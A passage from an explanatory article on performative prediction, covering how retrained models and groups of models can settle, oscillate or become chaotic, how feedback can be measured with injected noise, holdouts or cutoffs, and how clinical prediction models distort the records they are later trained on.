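Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how stable and optimal models differ. A feature $x$ is either −1 or 1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is $\tfrac12 + \theta x$. The true chance is $\tfrac12 + mx + e\theta x$, where $m$ is the coin's natural bias and $e$ is how strongly the prediction influences the coin.

The best fit to the data from the current model is $m + e\theta$, so retraining settles at $m/(1-e)$, just as in the lender's loop. To find the optimum, one has to substitute the true chance into the squared error, which gives a performative risk of

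$$\tfrac14 - 2m\theta + (1-2e)\theta^2$$

and this is lowest at $m/(1-2e)$. For $m = 0.1$ and $e = 0.2$, the stable model is 0.125 and the optimal model is 0.167.

When $x$ is 1, the stable model predicts a 62.5% chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, but heads comes up only 63.3% of the time. Its loss is still slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A lender that minimised performative risk might similarly push some borrowers towards default, because a near-certain default is easy to predict.

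If the influence is weak, choosing a stable model instead of an optimal one makes little difference. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. If the influence is strong, a stable model can be as bad as possible. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) considered predictions that affect outcomes but not features. He proved that calibrated predictions always exist and can be found, however abruptly outcomes respond. Calibrated means that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. He also proved that these predictions can have the highest performative risk of any available.

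In an extreme case, every prediction fulfils itself, so if a school predicts a 50% chance of graduation for every student, half of them graduate. That prediction is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling students apart. Predicting 100% for everyone, or 0% for everyone, would also be perfectly calibrated, and would always be right. Both have a squared error of zero, although students would prefer the 100% prediction.

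### Several models that share data

When several organisations deploy models, each organisation's data depend on all the models. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of mapping apps that forecast travel times. Drivers choose routes using all the apps, and each app retrains on the resulting traffic data.

Narang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. At a performatively stable equilibrium, no organisation would change its model given the current data. At a Nash equilibrium, no organisation could lower its loss by changing its model, even allowing for how the data would change in response. Ordinary retraining can lead only to the performatively stable kind, since it ignores the organisation's own effect on the data. To look for a Nash equilibrium, an organisation has to learn that effect, and Narang and colleagues could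 guarantee finding one only under quite restrictive conditions.

For organisations that retrain at the same time, they proved convergence to a unique performatively stable equilibrium when

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\beta_i \varepsilon_i}{\alpha}\right)^2} < 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the sensitivity of organisation $i$'s data to all the organisations' models together, $\beta_i$ is its smoothness, and $\alpha$ is the curvature they all share. The sum covers all the organisations, so the group can be unsafe even if each organisation would be safe alone.

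A linear example shows how few models it can take to make a feedback loop run away. Suppose several identical models predict the same quantity, which would be 10 if nobody predicted it. Each model lowers the outcome by 0.3 times its own prediction. The collective influence is the sum of these multipliers, so it is 0.9 for three models and 1.2 for four. In each round, every model refits, and its new prediction is 10 minus the collective influence times its current prediction.

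| Round | Three models | Four models | Four models, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 12.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.81 | −4.88 | 4.54 |
| 4 | 8.37 | 15.86 | 4.55 |
| Long run | 5.26 | No limit | 4.55 |

A single model would settle within a few rounds. Three models also settle, but slowly, because each round multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by −0.9. With a fourth, the multiplier becomes −1.2 and the swings grow. Narang and colleagues' condition gives the same boundary, because its left-hand side is 0.9 for three models and 1.2 for four. This instability can arise without anyone making a mistake, since the fourth organisation may have tested its model thoroughly and found it safe on its own.

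In the last column, each organisation moves only halfway from its old prediction to the new fit. The multiplier is then −0.1, and the models settle almost at once. If each organisation moves a fraction $s$ of the way and the collective influence is $L$, the models converge when $s < 2/(1+L)$. Half steps work for up to nine models with an influence of 0.3 each, and larger groups need smaller steps.

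Gradual updating works only when outcomes move against predictions. If each of the four models raised the outcome by 0.3 times its prediction, the gain would be 1.2, and moving halfway would only slow the growth from 20% a round to 10%. An organisation therefore needs to know whether outcomes move with or against its predictions before relying on gradual updates alone.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved a stronger result about collective influence for a more realistic learning rule, exponentiated gradient descent. Each model is a set of weights on the features, and the rule scales each weight up or down according to its contribution to the error, with the learning rate setting the size of the adjustment. If the learning rates are small enough relative to the collective influence, the models converge to the stable point. But for any fixed learning rate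 that the learners share, there is a "carrying capacity", a level of collective influence above which the system can become chaotic. Chaotic here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again.

In one of their simulations, the stable weight on the first feature was 0.7. With a collective influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moved erratically for all 100 rounds. Lower learning rates brought it to 0.7, and noisy estimates of the error did not change either outcome. Their formula implies that at a learning rate of 0.05, the stable point stops attracting nearby models once the collective influence exceeds about 8.5.

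In the linear example, learners refit completely or move a fixed fraction of the way there, and their predictions can take any value, so an unstable system swings ever wider but remains predictable. In Piliouras and Yu's setting, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so a learner that overshoots lands elsewhere in the same limited range, and repeated overshooting can turn into chaos. Their chaos theorem covers two features, and the proof starts all the learners from the same model. The boundary between three and four models comes from the linear example and is not an estimate of Piliouras and Yu's carrying capacity.

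Adding a model does not always increase the models' collective influence. Piliouras and Yu suggest thinking of a model's influence as a hedge fund's capital. Collective influence rises if a new fund brings new money, but stays the same if ten funds divide the capital that one used to manage. The number of models is therefore a poor measure of danger unless one also knows whether new models add influence or take it from others.

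### Guarantees for strong or abrupt responses

Until recently, almost every proof of stability required the data to respond weakly and smoothly to changes in the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed that requirement by allowing a mixture of models in place of a single one. An organisation deploys a mixture by picking one of the models in it at random for each prediction. The mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

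Farina and Perdomo proved that an equal mixture of all the models that a no-regret algorithm has deployed is approximately stable, with an error no larger than the algorithm's average regret. Regret is the difference between a learner's total loss and the total loss of the best fixed model, chosen with hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The proof is short because no-regret algorithms are already designed to work when an opponent sees each model before choosing the next data. Data that changes in response to predictions can be no harder to handle than data chosen by that opponent. The rest of the proof shows that the cases the learner observed represent the data well on average, because each is a fresh draw from the data produced by the model in use at the time.

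In the ward of similar patients, retraining on only the latest data made the models alternate between 0 and 1, and every one of them was wrong. If the hospital instead retrains on all its records so far, starting from a prediction of 1, its successive models are 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, which approach one half. Later retrainings tend to move the model less, because each new record is a smaller share of the total. This is the half-step remedy with steps that shrink over time, so the model also responds slowly to real changes such as a new disease.

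Farina and Perdomo extended the result to any number of learners, however strong their collective influence. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, the joint history of their models is a stable mixture. This is of limited help to separate companies because the mixture is over whole rounds. To reproduce it, they would have to agree on a past round and all redeploy their models from it. The theorem also describes the whole history of models, and the models in use today may still be changing.

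Another limit is that a loop can meet the definition of stability after running to an extreme. Suppose that outcomes follow predictions with a gain of 1.2, and the software caps its predictions at 100. The predictions climb to 100 and stay there, which counts as performatively stable because no permitted model fits the resulting data better. The urn model of policing that ends with every patrol in one district has also settled. Farina and Perdomo argue that common algorithms prevent runaway loops. This is true in the sense that switching models eventually no longer improves the learner's predictions, but the loop can still drive outcomes to an extreme before then.

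Mixtures can also require many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their new algorithm repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible models. For a model with $d$ parameters and a tolerated error of $\delta$, it needs roughly $d \log(1/\delta)$ deployments. Ignoring constants, a ten-parameter model with a tolerance of 0.001 would need about 70, where the earlier approach could need thousands. Because the number of deployments grows with the number of parameters, the algorithm offers little to anyone running a large neural network. The paper also connects the old theory to the new one by showing that when the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is at most 1, averaging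 the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

### Learning from people the model has already affected

An organisation can have a stable model and still know little about people outside its data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model generalises from a sample to a whole population when the model has already changed the sample. In one example, a job centre in Bavaria offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, retrains its model on the results and hopes to use the retrained model across Germany.

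They proved upper limits on the model's extra error. One part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows. The other part depends on the share of people in the sample whose data changed in response to predictions, and on how many times the organisation has retrained. The effect of retraining depends on the sensitivity multiplied by $1 + L_a$, where $L_a$ measures how far the best fit moves when the data change. If this product is above 1, the limit grows exponentially with the number of retrainings. At exactly 1 it grows linearly, and below 1 it levels off. The product plays much the same role as loop gain.

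This creates a trade-off, because the more job seekers the centre helps, the less it can learn from its records about those it has not helped. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks excellent until it is launched nationally.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the limits with records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, about 3%, had changed on at least one recorded feature. The limit on the gap between training error and true error was 0.3 units of log loss at 95% confidence, and 0.29 of that came from the 3% who changed. A model that always gives a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.69, so a guarantee of 0.3 is loose. They had no record of real predictions, so the example doesn't test the formula.

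The model fitted before any deployment has the tightest guarantee, and Rodemann and colleagues recommend it for people outside the sample. They also recommend keeping the altered data, because it shows what share of people respond to predictions. But a looser guarantee doesn't mean that a retrained model is worse, so someone choosing between the two would still want to compare them on people neither model has affected.

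### How well the assumptions hold

The classic convergence theorem requires the data to change smoothly as the model changes, and Farina and Perdomo call its restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Their evidence includes public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff received extra help, and graduation rates jumped at the cutoff. The objection is fair, but it does not apply equally to every system with a cutoff. If students' scores are well spread out, a small change to the model moves only the few near the cutoff, and the data as a whole change gradually. The danger is greater when many cases have the same score, or when a single prediction, such as a forecast price, determines everybody's decision at once.

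Even when data respond smoothly to a model's decisions, the response is rarely known. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, argue that firms cannot work out the smoothness constant without knowing what range of data their decisions might produce. The earth mover's distance is no easier to use, because the number of samples needed to estimate it grows exponentially with the number of features. Zhong, Liu and Liu propose a more accessible measure, which is how much the slope of each firm's loss changes between one retraining and the next, per unit of change in all the firms' models. Retraining converges if the curvature of the losses exceeds the combined size of these changes, and their algorithm adds curvature until it does.

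This is an improvement because a firm can calculate its own slope from its own data. But the condition combines measurements from all the firms, and competitors have little reason to share theirs. The measurements also cover only the models the firms have tried, so the response may be steeper for models just outside that range. An experiment on live data can estimate the gain more directly.

The response can also change over time because real users remember past predictions. In the basic theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the world reacts to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes work in which people lose trust in a model after inaccurate predictions, which changes its influence. A loop gain measured in a model's first month may therefore be wrong by its second year.

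A loop can still settle when responses are delayed, if the gain is safely below 1. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), Brown, Hod and Kalemaj studied a population of $k$ groups that respond to a new model at different times. Retraining still converged under the same condition as before, but more slowly. It converged whether an organisation retrained at every round or waited until all the groups had caught up.

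Delay does more damage when stability depends on small steps. In the linear example, half steps kept up to nine models stable. If each learner sees data that are one round old, the highest safe collective influence drops from 3 to 2, which allows only six models of influence 0.3. As the delay grows, the limit falls back towards 1, and half steps are hardly better than a full refit. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (2026) offers a partial remedy for a class of two-player games, in which learners converge much faster if they predict further ahead than the delay strictly requires. A company would first need to know how long its delay is, which is uncertain for a hospital model whose effects appear over several years.

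The remaining assumption is that all the learners retrain at the same moment. Real organisations mostly don't, which can help them. If the four models in the linear example take turns, each refitting on data that already reflect the previous refit, all four are within 0.7 of the equilibrium by their third turn. In that example, taking turns brings any number of models to the equilibrium as long as each has an influence below 1. Taking turns does not help when outcomes follow predictions with a total gain above 1, or if the learners end up retraining at the same time anyway. That could easily happen when they buy from the same vendor and receive its update on the same night.

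## Measuring the influence by experiment

A company can measure how strongly its predictions affect outcomes by changing some of them at random and observing the results. Ordinary records are rarely enough to measure this, because they show only what followed the predictions the company actually made.

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a search engine whose classifier rates results as "newsy" partly by how many clicks they get. The search engine promotes a highly rated result, the promotion brings more clicks, and the rating rises the next day. But a report about an earthquake would rate highly on both days even if the search engine ignored the ratings, because people want to read it. Today's and tomorrow's predictions are almost always strongly correlated, with or without feedback. Correlation can also hide feedback, because an unusually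 high rating tends to fall back towards normal and may do so even while feedback is pushing it up.

Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between a model's prediction tomorrow and the prediction it would have made if it had never published any. Nobody can observe both predictions for the same case. Switching the model off for a while would reveal the second one, but other programs may depend on the model, and it may be unclear what they should do without it.

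### Adding noise to the predictions

Their solution is to keep the model running and make its published predictions slightly wrong:

1. Compute the prediction for each case as usual, and draw a small random number, $\nu$, with a mean of zero.
2. Publish the prediction plus $\nu$, and record $\nu$.
3. In the next period, compute the new predictions as usual.
4. Regress the new predictions on the old noise.

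Because the noise is random, it is unrelated to earthquakes, trends or anything else that might affect tomorrow's predictions. If those predictions are higher where the noise was positive, the team can conclude that the published predictions changed the data, even without knowing how.

In the simplest case, raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by $\beta$, which is the loop gain over one period. The estimate and its standard error are

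$$\hat\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat y_{t+1}, \nu)}{\text{Var}(\nu)} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{natural}}}{\sigma_\nu \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\hat y_{t+1}$ is the new prediction, $\sigma_{\text{natural}}$ is the standard deviation of the new predictions without the noise, $\sigma_\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $n$ is the number of cases.

Suppose the natural standard deviation is 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 10,000 cases. The standard error is then 10/(1 × 100), or 0.1. A slope of 0.5 is five standard errors from zero, so the team would almost certainly detect it. A slope of 0.1 is only one standard error from zero, and chance alone produces an estimate at least that far from zero about a third of the time.

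But much of the natural variation is predictable, so the team can first use today's raw prediction to predict tomorrow's, then run the regression on what is left over. If this cuts the natural standard deviation to 3, the standard error falls to 0.03, and a slope of 0.1 becomes fairly clear. Without this step, the team would need about 111,000 cases to get the same precision.

Wager and colleagues extended the method to responses that curve or jump, and tested it on a classifier that a search engine was about to connect more closely to its other predictive systems. They used about 100,000 records from historical logs rather than live predictions. They fitted the classifier to half of the records and inserted artificial feedback into the rest, using about six rules that raised one of the classifier's inputs by a random amount after a positive prediction. Over five simulated periods, they added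 noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which is enough to move a 50% prediction to about 52.5%.

The estimated feedback had roughly the right shape, even though the rules broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The average effect was well within the classifier's ordinary noise, so engineers might not have spotted it without this method. But the researchers had told the software where to expect a sudden jump. They also could not tell from the pilot how much feedback the live system had.

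More noise makes the estimate more precise and the published predictions worse. Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015), in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, simulated this trade-off with 100,000 predictions a week for a year and a feedback slope of 0.3. Each week they used the latest estimate to remove feedback from the next predictions. With a noise level of 0.1, the corrected predictions were initially about as bad as uncorrected ones, then improved quickly but erratically. A level of 0.7 seemed about right, while 1.3 made the early predictions poor and added little stability later. The outcome's own random variation was 1, so noise of 0.7 is substantial, which may be acceptable in a search engine but probably not in a hospital.

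Adding noise to predictions also can't measure an effect that doesn't depend on the prediction's value. If publishing any score makes doctors more watchful, changing the score slightly won't isolate that effect. Measuring it would require comparing cases with and without scores.

Independent noise on each case misses influence through a variable that all the cases share, which is a more serious limitation for this subject. If 10,000 predictions jointly move one market price, the average of their noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. To measure this influence, the company would have to add the same noise to every prediction in a given week, so each week would count as a single observation. With the other figures unchanged, 100 weeks of data would give a standard error of 1, which is too large to detect a slope of 0.5.

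The noise would also average out in the lender's loop from the previous section, because retraining pools cases in a similar way. The lender could still measure how borrowers respond by regressing their defaults on the noise. Defaults are yes-or-no outcomes, which vary a lot, so the lender would need many loans. At a default rate of 12%, with noise of 1 percentage point, estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 106,000 loans.

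### Testing for influence between two organisations

Chamandy and colleagues considered a model that predicts whether a search has commercial intent, partly from the expected cost of an advertising click. Another team in the same company starts using the predictions to decide how many advertisements to consider. More advertisements then compete for the searches the model rates highly, click costs rise, and the model rates those searches higher still, even though nobody has retrained it. Chamandy and colleagues proposed secretly giving other teams only the noisy predictions. If the model's owners then found a slope above zero, they would know that undeclared consumers, which Sculley and colleagues had warned about, were making "rogue" use of its output.

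The same regression should also work between two organisations, although I infer this from the mathematics and neither Wager nor Chamandy and colleagues tried it. Suppose a property website publishes automated house valuations, and a mortgage lender has a model that uses sale prices. The website adds random noise of about 1% to its valuations and later gives the lender a log of the noise for each address. The lender matches the addresses to its own data and checks whether houses with positive noise sold for more. If sale prices typically differ from the raw valuations by 10%, then 10,000 sales give a standard error of 0.1, as in the earlier example. The lender can do this without seeing the website's model or showing the website its customers' data.

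If the lender's decisions might also affect the valuations, the lender could add its own noise to those decisions and let the website run the same test. In a simple linear loop, the loop gain is the product of the two slopes.

There are some practical difficulties:

- The organisations need a common identifier, such as an address or a product code, and a reasonable idea of the delay.
- A lender that tests 200 inputs at the usual 5% significance level should expect about ten false alarms, so it needs a stricter threshold or a second round of noise.
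- Influence weakens along a chain. If half of an error survives each of two steps, the slope is 0.25, and detecting it takes four times as many cases as detecting a slope of 0.5.
- The noise affects real people. If a 1% undervaluation lowers the sale price by 0.5%, the seller of a £300,000 house loses £1,500.

*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives confidence intervals for the parameters of several models that retrain on shared data, but its theory assumes that the data respond weakly and smoothly to changes in the models.

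### Alternatives to noise

Organisations that can't add noise, or that want to know a model's total effect rather than just the effect of a small change, have several other options.

| Method | What it identifies | Main cost | Who may be harmed | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random predictions | Whether the prediction changes the outcome | Useless predictions during the test | Anyone whose treatment depends on the prediction | Opposite effects in different groups cancel out |
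| Holdout set | Outcomes without this model | Less informed decisions for some people | People in the holdout | Staff apply what the model taught them to everyone |
| Cluster-randomised trial | The model's total effect on a site | Many sites | People at sites without the model | A few sites differ by chance |
| Staggered rollout | The same, as sites adopt the model | Delay | People at sites that wait | An outside trend looks like an effect |
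| Comparison at a cutoff | The effect on cases near the cutoff | Access to detailed records | Nobody new | Cases far from the cutoff respond differently |
| Outside test of performative power | How far a platform could steer its users | Recruiting volunteers | Volunteers, through a worse service | Volunteers are unlike other users |

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, studied the first option, in which a coin toss replaces the prediction. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates of some outcome after predictions of "no" and "yes", and $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates, the number of cases needed in each group is about

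$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

at the 5% significance level. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 98 cases per group, while telling 10% from 12% takes about 1,880. These are the sizes at which the expected difference only just reaches significance, so an experiment would still miss the effect about half the time. Doubling them gives roughly an 80% chance of success.

They also used data from a Japanese online fashion shop that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Treating the position as the prediction, they found that it affected clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small that they could detect it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 cases. A shop can run that many trials, but doctors can't randomly choose who gets palliative care, so this method is mostly useful where a wrong prediction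 does little damage.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that looks for changes in the mix of cases. The method divides cases into groups, forces a different prediction on each group, and swaps the predictions after a set period. If a type of case becomes more common whenever it receives a certain prediction, the predictions are probably the cause, since an outside trend would not follow the swaps. The tests used synthetic data and real datasets with artificial feedback. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, which is high for a test with a nominal significance level of 1%.

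### Measuring a platform's power from outside

Regulators and competitors usually can't change a platform's predictions, but they can sometimes change what its users see. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed measuring how much a firm could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. The firm's performative power is

$$P = \max_{b}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\,\big|z_i(b) - z_i(\text{current})\big|$$

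where $b$ ranges over the alternative algorithms that the firm could use, $m$ is the number of users or searches, and $z_i$ is the outcome for user or search $i$ under the algorithm in brackets. This is the average change under the most influential alternative, so testing any one alternative gives a lower bound.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension to measure how much the arrangement of a search results page influences what people click. The extension hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds, randomly chose whether to rearrange it, and recorded which result the user clicked. The 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches that showed a shopping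 box, a lower position combined with advertisements and boxes reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

These effects apply to one search at a time. To estimate Google's influence over a particular business, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagined a site that gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two. They calculated that Google could influence about a third of that traffic.

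The method assumes that rearranging one page doesn't affect what the user does on the next. This is plausible for small changes that users don't notice, but larger ones can make them leave. In its case against Google, the European Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because the quality of the results had got worse. The participants were also people the researchers knew and trusted, although the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK.

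The first result got the most clicks in every arrangement, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues concluded that all the rankings they tried were performatively stable. Google's own order seemed to reflect relevance better than the others, but a model that ranked results by clicks would have reproduced whichever order users saw. Any other company that trains on those clicks would inherit the distortion.

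When nobody can run an experiment, a cutoff can sometimes substitute for one. Hardt and colleagues suggest comparing items that a platform scored almost equally but displayed in different positions. A hospital could compare patients just above and just below the score that triggers an alert, since they should otherwise be much alike. This requires no new intervention, but it doesn't measure the alert's effect on patients far from the cutoff, and it fails if staff adjust scores to move patients across it. The accidental change to PredPol's inputs described earlier gave an even better comparison, but researchers can't count on such accidents.

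### Holdout sets

A holdout set is a group of cases for which nobody sees the model's predictions. It shows what happens without the model and provides retraining records that the predictions haven't influenced. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large a holdout should be. If $N$ is the total number of people and $n$ is the number in the holdout, the total cost is

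$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)(N-n)$$

Here $k_1$ is the average cost per person without a score, and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost per person with a score fitted to $n$ held-out people. A larger holdout leaves more people without a score but makes the next score more accurate. If $k_2(n)$ takes the simple form $c + a/n$, the total cost is lowest at

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{aN}{k_1 - c}}$$

Four times the population therefore needs only twice the holdout.

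Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 400,000 pregnancies over five years and used synthetic data to estimate how the score's accuracy improves with more cases. The best holdout size was 10,271, or about 2.6% of the pregnancies, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. A second method with fewer assumptions gave 13,313, but the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost the same (8,164 against 8,172). A slightly large holdout is generally safer than a slightly small one, because the expected harm rises faster when the holdout is too small.

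The published figures imply that going without the score caused roughly 17 to 32 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the 10,271 women in the holdout. The estimate is a range because the paper gives two slightly different rates of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%. The number is small relative to the whole population, but the women affected would not have chosen to bear this harm.

Spillover can make a holdout misleading. Suppose a score reduces complications from 20% to 15%, but doctors learn from it which symptoms matter and start treating their held-out patients better too. If complications in the holdout fall to 18%, the score appears to cut complications by 3 percentage points instead of 5. Competition for resources has the opposite effect. If nurses spend more time with high-scoring patients and less with those who have no score, the held-out patients do worse than they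 would have without the model, so its benefit looks too large.

A holdout also removes only one model's influence. A patient whom the kidney model never scored may still have a sepsis alert from another model, and an insurer's software may still decide which treatments to cover. Hospitals would need to coordinate their holdouts to measure the combined influence of these systems. No holdout can protect a shopper from a market price that every seller's software has already changed.

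Randomising whole clinics or hospitals reduces the first kind of spillover, because each doctor then works either with the score or without it. But patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less information. If a trial has 20 hospitals with 500 patients each, and 2% of the variation in outcomes is between hospitals, the 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 910 independent ones, which is 10,000 divided by 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11.

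In a staggered rollout, every site eventually gets the model, but in a random order. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial in Wales that introduced a model for predicting emergency admissions this way. More sites have the model as time passes, so the analysis must separate its effect from changes that happen anyway, such as a bad flu season. Once every site has the model, there are no sites without it left for comparison.

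### Whether to withhold a score from patients

The objection to clinical holdouts is that a doctor should use whatever information would help the patient, and a holdout deliberately withholds some of it. Chislett and colleagues accept that this conflicts with the duty to act in each patient's interests. It also raises a concern about honesty, because a patient who knew a score existed would reasonably expect to get one. Asking for consent would help with both problems, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else.

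The usual defence of randomised trials, that doctors don't know which treatment is better, doesn't apply here either, because a hospital updates a score when it believes the score helps.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing a holdout also harms patients, because the hospital must then either retrain on records that the old score has distorted or let the score go out of date. A holdout confines the harm to a small group, and those patients can still have every treatment their doctor recommends.

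The argument for a holdout is convincing when a missing score does little immediate harm. Chislett and colleagues think a case could be made for a holdout from Scotland's SPARRA score, which is only one of many things a family doctor considers. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a condition that can kill quickly. Asking for consent would not solve the problem, because these patients are too ill to give it freely.

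This leaves a gap, because the models that doctors act on most urgently also distort the records most. Chislett and colleagues acknowledge that the dangers of having no score and of having an inaccurate one generally rise together. The best time to experiment with such a model is before it is in general use, when doctors don't yet know whether it helps and the health service probably can't install it everywhere at once. Choosing the first hospitals at random would then deprive few patients of a proven benefit. But the experiment would not provide clean records for retraining the model five years later.

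## Training on clinical records that earlier models have changed

A hospital with no holdout set has to update its models on records that those models have already changed. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term label inversion for a recorded outcome that differs from what would have happened if nobody had used a model. For example, doctors may act on a model's warning and save a patient who would otherwise have died. The reverse can happen if they withhold a treatment that would have saved the patient because the model predicted a poor outcome.

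### Warnings that cancel themselves and forecasts that come true

As in the kidney example, successful warnings lead a retrained model to underestimate the risk. This error tends to be self-limiting because the loop gain is negative. If doctors respond less to the lower scores, more patients die, and retraining on records of those deaths raises the scores again.

A forecast that leads doctors to withhold treatment has a positive gain, so nothing corrects it. In the ECMO example from Balcarcel and colleagues, transplant patients with a predicted survival of 9% fall just under the 10% cut-off for receiving ECMO. When the hospital retrains the model after five years of denying them ECMO, their predicted survival falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but nobody in this group receives it, so the records can't show any improvement.

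If the true figure had been 11% from the start, an error of two percentage points would have kept the whole group from getting the treatment. Real doctors would probably make some exceptions, and those few patients would be the only evidence of the mistake.

### When an accurate model does harm

Hospitals usually judge a model by how well it separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

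van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this measure can rise while patients do worse. In their main example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people because of its side effects. It predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the people it would have helped.

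As an invented example, suppose the two groups are the same size and that, when everybody had radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group lived at least six months. The AUROC was 0.60. Without treatment, survival in the fast group drops to 20%. A monitoring team would see the AUROC rise to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the groups, even though a fifth of the fast group died within six months because they weren't treated.

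A change in AUROC therefore means little until one knows whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Who gets treatment with the model | Who got it before | If AUROC rises, the change was | If AUROC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients predicted to do well | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients predicted to do well | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients predicted to do badly | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
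| Patients predicted to do badly | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The top row shows the cancer centre. The bottom row shows a new kidney warning that leads to a new treatment, and in that case a falling AUROC is a good sign.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it made no difference to anybody's outcome. Had it changed a patient group's treatment, and had the treatment worked, the group's outcomes would have moved away from the prediction. So a hospital that sees perfect calibration year after year should ask whether anyone is acting on the scores.

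The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature, an unchanged mix of patients, and an old policy of treating everybody or nobody. With more features, benefits to some patients could cancel harm to others with the same score, and the model would stay calibrated. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper trial. But in their numerical experiments, ordinary treatment effects were enough to produce harmful cases, sometimes with a rise in AUROC of more than 0.1. They add that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring concentrates on predictive performance, which can't be used to distinguish harmful cases from beneficial ones.

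### A simulation of 130,000 admissions

The most detailed study of label inversion in this literature is by Vaid and colleagues, who posted it in November 2022 and published it in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. They took intensive care records from a Boston hospital (2008 to 2019) and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York (2010 to 2020), then changed some outcomes to imitate what doctors might have achieved with a model's help.

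The main setting is the effective intervention rate, the proportion of correct warnings that lead doctors to prevent the outcome. At a rate of 0.05, doctors prevent five deaths for every 100 correct warnings. The intervention rate is the proportion of correct warnings that change a patient's care, whether or not the change helps.

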